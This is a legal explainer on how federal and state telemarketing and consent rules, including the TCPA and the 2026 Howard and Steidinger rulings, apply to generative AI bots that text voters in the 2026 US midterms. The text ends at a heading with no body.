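# Consent and telemarketing rules for AI bots that text voters in the 2026 US midterms

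## How campaign texting bots work and which federal law applies

A campaign texting bot is a generative AI system that answers voters' text messages on behalf of a candidate or political group. US campaigns used these bots before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. A voter who replied to a campaign's text could ask about the candidate's position on schools or taxes, get an answer in under a minute, and keep texting for as long as they wanted.

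The main federal law on automated calls and texts is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, or TCPA. Congress passed it a year before anyone sent a text message, with in mind equipment that dialed numbers in bulk and equipment that played a recording to whoever picked up. Callers who use such equipment often need the recipient's permission first. Whether a campaign needs permission for its bot depends on how the statute's terms ("call," "artificial voice," "automatic telephone dialing system") apply to a chatbot.

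### From voter file to conversation

Every texting program begins with a list of phone numbers. States supply parties and candidates with a voter file, the record of who has registered to vote. The Markup's *How political campaigns use your phone's location to target you* (2022) describes this file as the foundation for all other campaign data. The file's contents vary by state. In Minnesota, according to CBS News' *How do campaigns have your cellphone number?*, the list that campaigns can buy includes a phone number only if the voter gave one when registering.

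Campaigns can buy phone numbers they don't already have from commercial data brokers. Some decide which people they want to reach and then pay a broker for the matching numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tired of text spam from political fundraisers?* (2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports that TargetSmart, a broker that serves campaigns, claims to hold 171 million cell phone numbers. A campaign can therefore easily text someone who has never had contact with it, which matters when the law requires consent.

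Next, the campaign prepares the bot. Convos, a startup that launched in 2025 as PubSent, trains an AI agent on the biography, platform, policies and events that clients supply for their candidate, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. For a state supreme court race in Wisconsin in April 2026, the company added the candidate's voting history as a legislator and the election details that voters were asking about, Deseret News reported.

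Tom Carroll, Convos's chief executive, has said the product differs from chatbots such as ChatGPT because it draws only on the client's own material. But software that can respond to an unforeseen question in any language is composing its replies, even if the facts in them come from the client.

A human writes and sends the first message in almost all cases, and the AI steps in when the recipient responds, according to Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist whose nonprofit, the Center for Campaign Innovation, urges campaigns on the right to adopt new tools (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, NPR, July 12). Sending by hand in bulk is an established practice called peer-to-peer (P2P) texting. A worker or volunteer uses a platform loaded with numbers and clicks once to send each message. Campaigns favor P2P texting partly for legal reasons,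 though whether the click keeps a platform outside the TCPA is disputed.

Campaigns & Elections, a trade magazine, gives a different account, in which the AI agent itself sends the "starter texts." That wording may be loose, since a person can still click to send an opening written in the bot's voice. The difference matters because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes and enforces rules under the TCPA, tells campaigns that they may text people without prior consent if they send the messages manually, but not if they use an autodialer. A campaign that couldn't show which method it used would have difficulty defending texts it sent without consent.

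Convos advises its clients to open with a short text in which the bot says a sentence, introduces itself and asks a question, because the aim is to get a reply. Once the voter answers, the bot responds within 30 seconds, according to Carroll, and the voter can text the same number at any time until the campaign ends. The software also collects what voters say. Convos reports the most common questions and frustrations to campaigns, which use such information to shape later messages.

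Many voters who ask campaigns to stop texting don't use the standard word. In *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, an opinion piece for a New Jersey business publication, Carroll (2026) wrote that opt-outs "can come in many forms other than the traditionally recognized STOP." Campaigns often use several vendors and sending numbers, so a voter may opt out on one number and still get texts from another. Carroll sells a product meant to solve this problem, but his description is easier to believe because it reflects badly on his industry. Convos says its system can tell from context when a person wants the texts to end.

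Some of the bots' sharpest critics work in political texting. Josh Justice, who runs the P2P platform Peerly, told Javaid that he does not think it ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, and that a disclaimer would help but not solve the problem. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which runs texting for progressive groups, worries about false answers and about people goading a bot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Both men sell the older service that bots could replace, but their worries don't depend on that. Neither do those of Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who gets up to five political texts a day and says she "really can't tell who they're coming from."

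### How many voters the bots reached

Nearly every published number on the use of these bots comes from a company that sells them or a group that paid for one. NPR had difficulty establishing how many campaigns were using generative AI to text voters, and the vendors said their clients were reluctant to go public. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political, said this was because candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and because nobody knows yet what the public will think of the tool.

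Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, was aiming for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached roughly half that target by July. Vector Political said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. By its figures, about 5 to 10% of people reply, and 10 to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, or between 0.5% and 2% of everyone texted.

Vector's numbers appear inconsistent, because 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts is a response rate of 1.2%, not 5%. Most likely, the firm counts texts in one figure and people in the other. If each voter received five texts, the 2.5 million texts went to 500,000 people, and a 5% response would be 25,000 conversations. The company has not published the breakdown, so this is a guess.

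The Wisconsin Supreme Court race produced a second, lower reply rate. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that, according to the group Defend Our Courts, more than 1.1 million voters received its texts and over 10,000 responded. That is about 0.9%, well below the 5 to 10% a campaign might plan for, and it comes from the largest single deployment with published numbers. The group supported Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, who won easily. Its texts disclosed that they came from a bot: "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions any time." Defend Our Courts targeted voters it had identified as undecided, whereas campaigns more often text people already inclined to support them, which may explain part of the gap. The effort also lasted less than three weeks.

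Taylor's own campaign told the station that it "can't control the activity of outside groups." This arrangement is common in American elections, so the group responsible for a bot may be a political committee that few voters have heard of.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published on October 30, 2026, reports that "a growing number" of campaigns are using chatbots to text voters. One is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and has drafted a proposal to block new data centers that local people don't want. He said the decision to use chatbots was probably the most complicated of his campaign.

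Parsi and Defend Our Courts are both on the Democratic side, which is a little surprising because Republicans are usually said to have taken up AI faster. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, cited in Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), found that 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily in their work, compared with 49% of Democratic consultants. The survey covered AI of every kind, so it can't show which party's voters were hearing from bots.

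### The Telephone Consumer Protection Act

The TCPA's main provisions are in 47 U.S.C. § 227, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. Two of its subsections matter most for campaign texting bots, and they work on different principles.

Section 227(b) forbids any person to call a mobile phone using an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called, except in an emergency. An autodialer, which the statute calls an "automatic telephone dialing system," is equipment with the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. The FCC treats texts as calls, so it applies the same ban to texts that a campaign sends with an autodialer, known as robotexts.

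The ban on autodialed and artificial-voice calls to mobile phones has no exception for politics, so a candidate's appeal for votes needs consent just as an insurance company's sales pitch does. It applies to "any person," including candidates, vendors, outside groups like Defend Our Courts, and senders abroad if the recipient is in the United States. For home landlines, the FCC lets campaigns make up to three prerecorded calls in any 30 days without prior consent.

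In section 227(c), Congress directed the FCC to protect residential phone customers from "telephone solicitations," defined as calls or messages that encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in something. The national Do Not Call registry, the list of numbers that telemarketers may not contact, grew out of this subsection in 2003. According to the FCC, campaign calls and texts are exempt from the registry. Campaigns sometimes rely too much on this exemption. Section 227(c) does not permit any communication that section 227(b) prohibits, so a text that is exempt from the Do Not Call rules can still be illegal if the recipient did not consent to it.

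Both subsections give recipients a private right of action, which lets them sue the sender without waiting for the government. Under section 227(b), a person can sue over a single unlawful call or text. They can recover their actual monetary loss or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and can ask the court to order the sender to stop. If the sender acted willfully or knowingly, the judge may triple the award, raising $500 to $1,500 per violation. Under section 227(c), a person must have received more than one call within 12 months by or on behalf of the same entity. The amount is "up to" $500, which the judge may triple on the same grounds. The sender has a defense if it took due care to put reasonable procedures in place to prevent such calls.

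State attorneys general can also sue for the same $500 or $1,500 per violation when they see a pattern of violations against their residents, but they must do so in federal court. The TCPA allows stricter state laws on autodialers, recorded voices and solicitations within a state's borders.

The FCC can fine violators of section 227(b). It must give notice of the charge within one year of an ordinary violation or four years of an intentional one, and it may add up to $10,000 to the penalty if the violation was intentional. The Federal Trade Commission, the government's general consumer protection agency, shares jurisdiction over robocalls.

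Collecting FCC fines is harder. The agency can't go to court over an unpaid fine and has to refer the case to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases referred between January 2018 and November 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), and the government collected none of the penalties imposed in 2023 during that year. Many of the robocallers in these cases are hard to find or unable to pay. A campaign with a treasurer and public filings is easier to find and usually better able to pay. Even so, the enforcement record suggests that campaigns have more to fear from voters who sue than from the FCC.

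### An example campaign

Suppose a campaign takes 100,000 mobile numbers from a voter file. None of these voters has given the campaign a number or agreed to hear from it. Staff members and volunteers use a texting platform and click send for each opening message. About 7,000 voters reply, and the bot writes every answer to them without a person reviewing it.

In one conversation, the voter writes "please leave me alone" but never uses the word STOP. In another, the bot sends the voter a spoken message in the candidate's cloned voice (synthetic speech that imitates the candidate).

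Vendors describe most of this as ordinary practice. The 7% reply rate falls within Vector Political's range, though at the Wisconsin rate only about 900 people would have answered. The spoken message is the most speculative part. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios that AI agents persuading voters by phone were still "on the horizon." Cloned voices were already in use during the 2024 primaries, when New Hampshire voters received robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden and told them not to vote. Those calls led the FCC to act against AI-generated voices in calls.

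Lawyers argue over each term because the damages can be large. If a court found that all 100,000 opening texts broke section 227(b), and every recipient sued, the campaign would owe at least $50 million, and as much as $150 million if it had acted knowingly. If the clicking keeps those texts outside the section, the campaign owes nothing for them. Sending the spoken message without consent would cost $500 to $1,500 per voter, or $3.5 million to $10.5 million if it went to all 7,000 who replied.

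Whether this campaign has broken the law comes down to five questions, best taken in this order:

1. Is the message telemarketing? If it is, the Do Not Call rules and stricter standards of consent come into play. An appeal for votes sells nothing, but campaigns also ask for money and some sell merchandise.

2. Is it a call? Section 227(b) restricts calls, and the FCC has long counted texts among them. Courts need not agree. In 2026 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone* that texts are not telephone calls under certain provisions of the TCPA, a ruling that the National Consumer Law Center's *Best practices today's fast changing TCPA environment* describes as a complication for people who sue over texts.

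3. Did the campaign use an autodialer or an artificial voice? For the 100,000 opening texts the answer depends on the platform and on the people clicking. For the 7,000 conversations no one clicks at all, so the argument has to be about what the software does when it replies. The cloned voice raises a separate issue, since the TCPA doesn't define "artificial."

4. Did the voter consent, and does that consent still stand? Nobody on the list agreed to the first text. The 7,000 did choose to write back, which may count as permission for an answer but perhaps not for a voice message. And "please leave me alone" has to mean something, even to a system that was waiting for STOP.

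5. Must the bot identify itself as a bot? This obligation is separate from consent. It comes largely from state law: North Dakota and California, for instance, require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

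## Why political texts escape most telemarketing rules

A text that asks for a vote isn't telemarketing under federal rules because it doesn't try to sell anything. Campaigns can therefore text people whose numbers are on the Do Not Call registry, and they don't need the signed consent that a store needs before sending sales texts with an autodialer. A campaign can lose this freedom if its messages start selling things, and a bot that writes its own replies could start selling merchandise such as hats without anyone on the staff planning it.

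### The FCC's definitions

The FCC's definitions are in 47 CFR 64.1200. *Delivery restrictions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), gives the wording in force in July 2026. Telemarketing means placing a call or sending a message to encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in "property, goods, or services." An advertisement is material about the "commercial availability or quality" of any of those. Telephone solicitation covers the same calls and messages as telemarketing, except those that the recipient invited or permitted, those to people who have an established business relationship with the sender, and those made by or for a tax-exempt nonprofit.

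The opening text in the example campaign might read, "Can Jane Smith count on your vote on November 3?" A voter can't buy, rent or invest in anything by saying yes. Governing is arguably a service, but nobody purchases it with a vote, and it isn't commercially available. The text therefore meets none of the three definitions, and neither does the bot's answer to a question about schools or taxes.

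Under these definitions, the campaign is exempt from the Do Not Call registry because the registry rule prohibits only telephone solicitations. Staff can text all 100,000 numbers without checking them against the registry, while a business has to check its numbers against a copy no more than 31 days old. For the same reason, the federal ban on soliciting people before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. doesn't apply.

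The campaign also doesn't need the strictest form of consent to appeal for votes. That form applies to a business that uses an autodialer or an artificial voice to send advertising or telemarketing to a mobile phone. The business needs a signed agreement from the recipient, though the signature can be electronic. The agreement must give the phone number, authorize the seller to send such messages to it, and make clear that the person doesn't have to sign in order to buy anything.

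Campaigns still need consent to send autodialed texts, though that consent can be oral. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the law describes written consent as the general requirement for robotexts to mobile phones, but its table limits that requirement to commercial messages.

### The Telemarketing Sales Rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first adopted its separate *Telemarketing Sales Rule* in 1995. The rule, as published in the eCFR, defines telemarketing as a "plan, program, or campaign" that uses more than one interstate telephone call to induce people to buy goods or services or make a charitable contribution. A request for a vote is outside this definition too.

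Whether fundraising escapes the rule is less obvious, because the rule defines a charitable contribution as "any donation or gift of money or any other thing of value," with no exception for politics. Read literally, that definition includes a $25 donation to a Senate candidate.

The FTC's telemarketing rule originally covered only sales, until Congress extended it to charitable fundraising in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The FTC then proposed a definition of charitable contributions that expressly excluded donations to political clubs, committees and parties, along with some religious groups. Several commenters objected, including Hudson Bay, which argued that giving favored groups better access to the public violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection.

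The FTC dropped the exclusion from the final version, the *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2003), but explained that it still didn't consider political fundraising covered by the rule. It reasoned in a footnote that the common law has long distinguished political organizations from charities, and that Congress regulates political fundraising through other statutes.

In its guidance for users of the Do Not Call Registry, the FTC writes that political solicitations "are not covered by the TSR [Telemarketing Sales Rule] at all" because they fall outside the definition of telemarketing. Elsewhere, the FTC attributes the registry's exemption for political calls to the limits of its own authority.

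The exemption for political fundraising therefore rests more on the FTC's interpretation of its rule than on the rule's wording. A court could disagree, but that seems unlikely, since it would have to read "charitable" very broadly to cover a Senate race. A plaintiff or prosecutor would also have difficulty applying the rule to texts, because its definitions refer to telephone calls and don't mention text messages.

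### Donations, merchandise and surveys

Among texts that seek more than votes, a request for a donation is the easiest to classify. A donor gets nothing in exchange and so hasn't purchased goods or services under the FCC's definition. The FTC's exemption for political solicitations leads to the same result. The example campaign could ask all 7,000 voters who replied for $25 each without becoming a telemarketer.

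A text that sells a $30 campaign hat is telemarketing, because the FCC's definition depends on what the message encourages people to do and has no exception for candidates. The campaign's best defense is the exception for a "tax-exempt nonprofit organization." If the campaign qualifies, its hat texts aren't telephone solicitations, so the Do Not Call registry doesn't apply to them, and autodialed ones need only ordinary consent.

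The FCC's rule doesn't define that phrase. A candidate's committee would presumably claim the exception but might not succeed, and the FTC warns that under its own rule, tax-exempt status alone doesn't excuse an organization from the registry. Without the exception, the campaign would need a signed agreement or an established business relationship with each recipient whose number is on the registry. Buying a hat from the campaign in the previous 18 months would establish such a relationship.

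The campaign would probably also have to keep its own do-not-call list. The FCC requires anyone who makes telemarketing calls to residential customers to keep one, and the rule's wording has no exception for nonprofits. The sender must act on a do-not-call request within ten business days and honor it for five years.

In its 2003 explanation of its telemarketing rule, the FTC said the rule covers, for example, a for-profit telemarketer that sells goods on behalf of a political club. According to the FTC's compliance guide, a nonprofit that makes its own calls is outside the agency's jurisdiction, but a company it hires is not. The firm that runs the bot could therefore break a rule that doesn't apply to its client.

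Many fundraising texts combine a donation and a sale, such as by offering a sticker to anyone who donates $50. For charities, the FTC looks at which part predominates. It treats a donation with a token gift as a donation, and a purchase that sends part of the price to a good cause as a sale. If the same test applied to politics, a text offering the sticker would count as a donation request, but a text selling a campaign hat would count as a sales pitch.

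The FCC has no such test for autodialed texts. Its written-consent rule covers any message that "includes or introduces an advertisement," so an appeal for votes that ends with a line advertising hats could require the recipient's signed agreement. Campaigns that sell merchandise would do better to advertise it in separate texts, sent only to people who have agreed to get them.

The FCC's rules restrict nonprofits that mix advocacy with fundraising the least. Their texts don't count as telephone solicitations, and even their autodialed sales messages need only ordinary consent. The FTC's rule is harder to apply when a group hires a company to raise money. Paid fundraisers for charities are exempt from the national do-not-call registry, but they must keep a separate do-not-call list for each client and promptly make certain disclosures.

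Whether these duties apply to an advocacy group's fundraiser depends on what the money is for. In its 2003 explanation, the FTC wrote that "charitable contribution" covers donations solicited for any organization, but it also put political fundraising outside the rule. A text that asks for money to defeat a senator who is blocking a river cleanup could be either, because a gift to clean up the river is charitable and a gift to defeat the senator is political.

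The last case is a bot that opens with a survey and ends with a donation link. The FTC exempts calls made solely for a survey or poll, but not supposed surveys that are also sales pitches. A political donation isn't a sale, so a campaign doesn't become a telemarketer by disguising fundraising as a poll, though voters may well feel tricked.

Telemarketing rules can apply if the link leads to the campaign's store. The FTC's compliance guide treats a sales pitch that follows a non-sales call as a separate transaction, which the agency's telemarketing rule covers even if the earlier part of the call was exempt. The FCC's definition depends on the sender's purpose in sending a message, and each of the bot's replies is arguably a separate message. A campaign that instructs its bot to mention the store whenever a voter sounds friendly would have trouble denying that it meant to sell.

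The campaign is in a better position if the voter brings up the hats. A voter who asks where to buy one has invited the answer, and a product inquiry, unlike a question about taxes, also creates an established business relationship for three months. The campaign still needs the signed agreement if the platform is an autodialer.

### State laws in Texas and Florida

State telemarketing laws matter more since the Seventh Circuit ruled in *Steidinger* that private parties cannot sue over texts under the TCPA's do-not-call section. McTigue, Slawe and colleagues (2026) advised companies in *7th Circuit Finds That the Private Right of Action in Section 227(c)* to keep state laws in mind, because many may apply to texts.

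Texas has two such laws. The narrower one, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Telemarketing* chapter, has covered texts since 2009. It applies to unsolicited messages that try to sell a consumer good or service, offer credit for one, or "obtain information that may be used" to make such a sale. The chapter has no exemption for politics, but it doesn't cover texts from a campaign that asks only for votes or donations.

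Texas defines consumer goods as property normally used for personal, family or household purposes, which includes hats and T-shirts. A campaign can't send texts selling them to a number that has been on the Texas no-call list for 60 days. The list also includes Texas numbers on the national registry. The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation, or $3,000 if the sender acted willfully or knowingly. If 500 of the example campaign's 7,000 respondents were on the list and each got one text selling hats, the campaign could owe up to $500,000, or $1.5 million if it acted willfully or knowingly.

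The phrase about obtaining information is a particular risk for bots, since vendors promote them partly as a way to learn what voters care about. A survey used only to shape campaign messages is outside the law, but a campaign that also used the answers to decide who gets offers from its store would be much closer to what the phrase covers.

The other Texas law, the *Regulation of Telephone Solicitation* chapter of the Business and Commerce Code, is broader. It once covered only telephone calls, and the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) identified this mismatch between the two chapters as the problem to fix. The Texas Legislature passed a bill with no opposing votes that added texts and images to the chapter, effective September 1, 2025.

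The amended chapter defines a telephone solicitation as a message meant to induce someone "to purchase, rent, claim, or receive an item," and an item can be any property or service. A request for a vote or a plain donation still falls outside that definition. But a person can "claim" or "receive" something free, so the definition appears to cover offers of yard signs or rides to the polls, which campaigns often make.

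A campaign covered by the chapter would have to register with the secretary of state before texting anyone in Texas. Registration costs $200 and requires a $10,000 bond or similar security. The sender must also file any scripts it gives its salespeople. A campaign texting bot has no fixed script, so the closest equivalent may be the instructions and candidate material the vendor loads into it.

Texas legislators probably didn't have yard signs in mind when they wrote the chapter. Its stated purpose is to protect the public from deception in "the telephone solicitation business," and a campaign could argue that it isn't in that business. But the legislature told courts to read the chapter liberally, and it put the burden of proving an exemption on whoever claims it. The exemptions include newspaper subscriptions, food sales and section 501(c)(3) charities, but not campaigns. The exemption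 for businesses texting their own customers requires two years under the same name, which a committee formed for the 2026 election wouldn't have. A cautious campaign would wait for Texas voters to ask for a yard sign before offering one.

Florida's main telemarketing law is narrower. It covers texts that solicit "a sale of any consumer goods or services," according to the legal publisher Nolo, and requires prior written consent when the sender uses an automated system to choose and contact numbers. The Florida Statutes' *Telephone solicitation* (2023) defines a consumer to include a "recipient" of goods, but the message must still solicit a sale. The law therefore doesn't cover texts that offer a free yard sign or ask for votes or donations. It does cover texts selling campaign merchandise, and because its description of the equipment doesn't mention random or sequential numbers, a sender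 might need written consent for those texts even when using a platform that isn't an autodialer under the TCPA.

Florida's law on texting people who have told a sender to stop, in the 2016 version published by the Florida Senate, bars sellers and charities from texting them again but doesn't mention campaigns. A separate licensing law, the Florida Telemarketing Act, expressly exempts soliciting for political purposes, according to a 2023 Florida Senate staff analysis. Connecticut's do-not-call rules also exempt calls from political campaigns, according to the state's *Do Not Call Registry* page.

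## Whether a text message counts as a call

As of the end of 2026, a campaign that texts voters should assume a text is a call. The FCC takes that view, and in January 2026 a federal appeals court agreed for section 227(b), the part of the TCPA that requires consent for autodialed and artificial-voice calls. But in July another appeals court held that a text isn't a "telephone call" under the part of section 227(c) that lets people sue over do-not-call violations.

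Political messages are exempt from the do-not-call rules, so the July ruling does not directly affect a campaign that asks only for votes. But if courts applied its reasoning to section 227(b), federal law would no longer require campaigns to get consent before texting anyone, whatever equipment they used.

### How texts became calls

Congress didn't define "call" in 1991. The FCC said in a 2003 order that the restrictions on autodialed calls also apply to texts. For the next two decades, courts had two reasons to accept this. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Many courts also thought that the Hobbs Act, which sends challenges to FCC orders directly to the appeals courts, required trial judges to follow the FCC's interpretations in ordinary lawsuits.

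In *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted the FCC's view that a text message counts as a call. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. It noted in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016) that nobody in the case disputed that a text was a call, and it assumed the same in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021).

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, calls this history a "precedential cascade" in which each court cited the last. The description fits the Supreme Court cases, but it fits *Satterfield* less well because the judges there also considered the ordinary meaning of "call" and the purpose of the law.

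Neither reason for following the FCC still applies. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. In June 2025, it held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unwanted faxes, that the Hobbs Act doesn't bind district courts to the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA in private suits, according to the law firm Steptoe. Trial judges must now interpret the statute themselves, using ordinary methods, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect." *McLaughlin* didn't decide whether texts are calls, but it allowed defendants to reopen that question, which the FCC had seemed to settle in 2003.

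Trial courts soon disagreed about texts in do-not-call cases. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed claims over marketing texts, and two Florida courts followed. The judge in one of the Florida cases, against CVS, wrote that "no ordinary person would think of a text message as a 'telephone call,'" according to Kilpatrick's *TCPA* (2025). An Indiana court paused a suit against the retailer Fashion Nova until the appeals court above it had ruled. Courts in the Ninth Circuit and in the Fifth, which includes Texas, continued to count texts as telephone calls, according to Brennan, Mills and Johnson of the law firm Hogan Lovells.

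### The Republican National Committee's video text

The January ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), concerned a political text. On October 24, 2020, the Republican National Committee (RNC) texted the plaintiff, Arizona resident Jacob Howard. The text began "Ivanka's message..." and urged him to find his early voting location through a link. It included a video of Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter. Howard's phone downloaded the video automatically but showed only a still image with a play button.

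Howard said he had never agreed to hear from the RNC. He sued on behalf of everyone in the country who had received a similar video text from the RNC without consent in the previous four years, and asked for at least $500 per violation. He claimed that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice, not that the RNC had used an autodialer. The judges therefore had to decide whether the text was a call and, if so, whether the RNC had made it using a recorded voice.

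All three judges agreed that the text was a call. Judge Daniel Collins, writing for the majority, acknowledged that *Satterfield* had relied on *Chevron* but concluded that the result would be the same without it. A 1981 dictionary defined a call as communicating, or trying to communicate, with a person by telephone, and people send texts mainly from one phone to another.

Collins also considered what the TCPA is meant to prevent. An autodialed text usually makes the phone buzz, chime or light up with a preview, which disturbs a person much as ringing does. Some people turn these notifications off, but a voice call is still a call when the ringer is off.

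Collins and one other judge nevertheless ruled for the RNC because the video did not play automatically. Section 227(b) makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" a call using an artificial or prerecorded voice, and they read those verbs as referring to how a call begins. The RNC's call began with written words and a silent image. Howard would hear Ivanka Trump only if he tapped the video, which was like telling a live caller that he was willing to listen to a recording. Collins warned that a broader reading could outlaw the recorded messages that businesses play to people on hold.

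The majority had more trouble with voicemail, because the Ninth Circuit had already allowed a suit over a prerecorded voicemail, which a person also has to choose to play. Collins answered that someone who plays such a voicemail hears only the recording. That is true, but it doesn't fully explain why pressing play matters in one case and not in the other.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She agreed that a text is a call, but accused her colleagues of adding a requirement to the statute, which doesn't say that the call must begin with the recorded voice. In her view, the words and the video arrived together as a single call, and the recorded voice was part of its content. EPIC, a privacy group, objected to the ruling in *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026). EPIC and the National Consumer Law Center had filed a brief arguing that video texts are calls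 containing prerecorded voices.

For the example campaign, the ruling matters most for the spoken message in the candidate's cloned voice. In the Ninth Circuit's states, the bot could probably send this message without consent as an audio file that the voter has to tap, even if the cloned voice is "artificial." The campaign would lose that protection if the bot phoned the voter and began to speak, or left the message as a voicemail. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *Howard*, so a campaign with voters in several regions would be taking a risk.

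The trial judge in *Howard* gave a second reason for dismissing one of the two claims. He treated the RNC as a tax-exempt nonprofit that could rely on the FCC's exemption for occasional prerecorded calls to residential lines. The appeals court did not rule on this point, but the trial judge's view gives some support to a candidate's committee that claims nonprofit status under the FCC's rules.

Campaigns cannot rely on *Howard* for their written texts. A text counts as a call in the western states, so the 100,000 opening messages need consent there if the campaign's platform is an autodialer.

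### Three reasons for excluding texts, and the replies

The July ruling, *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, involved a company that advertised home sleep tests by text and phone. The plaintiffs said Blackstone contacted them even though they had joined the Do Not Call registry or told the company to stop. They sued under section 227(c)(5), which lets people sue over do-not-call violations if they received "more than one telephone call" in a year. The trial judge dismissed their federal claims. On July 14, 2026, a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel unanimously affirmed in an opinion by Judge Thomas Kirsch.

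Kirsch started with what "telephone call" meant when Congress passed the TCPA in 1991. *Seventh Circuit Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provision Does Not Cover Text*, by Maatman, Riley and Garippo, quotes the definitions he used. A telephone was an "instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance," and to call was to get, or try to get, into communication by telephone. Kirsch concluded that a telephone call was communication by sound. Text messages don't reproduce sound, and the first one wasn't sent until 1992.

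The date is weaker evidence than it seems, as Kirsch partly conceded. According to Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*, he accepted that a word's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts a statute, but that new things can later fit that meaning. "Money" means a medium of exchange, which now includes a paycheck that arrives electronically. Similarly, "telephone call" could mean an attempt to communicate by telephone, which would now include texting.

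Kirsch's argument therefore depends on the word "sounds" in the definition of "telephone." A modern phone still reproduces sounds at a distance, but people also use it to send text. The Ninth Circuit relied on almost the same definition of "call" and reached the opposite conclusion. Ordinary speech supports Kirsch better than his dictionaries do, because most people would say that someone who promised to call and then sent a text had not kept the promise.

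Kirsch next compared phrases within the statute. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) explains that Congress defined a telephone solicitation as a "telephone call or message" but mentioned only a "telephone call" when it gave people the right to sue. Courts generally presume that a change of wording is deliberate. Kirsch inferred that Congress knew the difference between calls and messages and left messages out of the right to sue. He found support in the provisions on faxes, which also send text over a phone line and which Congress treated as messages.

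But if "call" could not have meant a text in 1991, neither could "message," so Congress must have had something else in mind. Elsewhere in the statute, section 227(b) restricts calls that use a recorded voice "to deliver a message," so there a message is what a call conveys, not an alternative to a call. Congress may have added "or message" to the definition of solicitation only to make sure that it covered recorded sales pitches.

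A plaintiff in a different case argued that the two phrases mean the same thing. The judge rejected this because different words are presumed to have different meanings, according to Burr & Forman's *Another Court Holds Text Messages Not Subject to Do-Not-Call Registry TCPA Claims*. That presumption makes the comparison of phrases the strongest part of *Steidinger*, because the plaintiffs' reading makes "or message" nearly redundant and Kirsch's does not.

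Oddly, under Kirsch's reading, the FCC can forbid a text but the person who receives it can't sue. He thought Congress could reasonably have wanted this, because it had found that telemarketing calls can tie up lines needed in an emergency, which spam texts don't do. But in a 2017 case that Collins cited in *Howard*, the Ninth Circuit held that the TCPA protects "privacy rights and privacy rights alone." A stream of unwanted texts can disturb a person's privacy without tying up phone lines.

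The plaintiffs also pointed out that the FCC had long treated texts as calls. Under *McLaughlin*, Kirsch owed that view respect but didn't have to adopt it, and he decided the question afresh. As WilmerHale notes, the FCC had developed its interpretation for other provisions of the TCPA. The plaintiffs further argued that Congress had accepted the FCC's position by amending the statute several times without correcting it. Kirsch thought this was possible, but noted that Congress had expressly added texts to other parts of section 227 and could have done the same here.

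A defender of the FCC can answer that "appropriate respect" should matter when the agency has held the same view since 2003 and an entire industry has planned around it. One of the later amendments also supports Kirsch less than he supposed. Congress extended the caller identification rules to "a call made using a voice service" and, separately, to text messages. If every call were a voice call, the words "using a voice service" would be unnecessary.

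Even without these replies, the point about the FCC only removes a reason to think that texts are calls. It can't show that they aren't, and the judges in *Howard* reached the FCC's conclusion without deferring to the agency.

### Whether the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about how much the two courts' rulings conflict. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes a "direct conflict" that the Supreme Court will almost certainly have to resolve. American Legal Blogger (2026) stresses that the Seventh Circuit interpreted only section 227(c)(5) and didn't hold that texts fall outside section 227(b). A judge could match both courts' results by allowing suits over autodialed texts and dismissing suits over texts sent to numbers on the Do Not Call registry.

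The reasoning in *Howard* and *Steidinger* is harder to reconcile. Maatman and colleagues suggest that "any call," the phrase they take *Howard* to have interpreted, may differ in meaning from "telephone call," the phrase in *Steidinger*. This distinction fits only half of *Howard*. Howard sued under two provisions, one restricting "any call" made to mobile phones and the other restricting "any telephone call" made to residential lines. His mobile phone also counted as a residential line, and the Ninth Circuit treated the RNC's text as a call under both provisions.

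In the same year, two appeals courts disagreed about whether "telephone call" in the 1991 statute includes a text. A judge could minimize the disagreement by arguing that Collins never discussed the extra word "telephone" and didn't need to decide what a call was because the RNC won anyway. That argument would weaken *Howard* as authority outside the western states, but judges in those states would still have to treat an autodialed text as a call under *Satterfield*.

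### If the reasoning reached the consent rule

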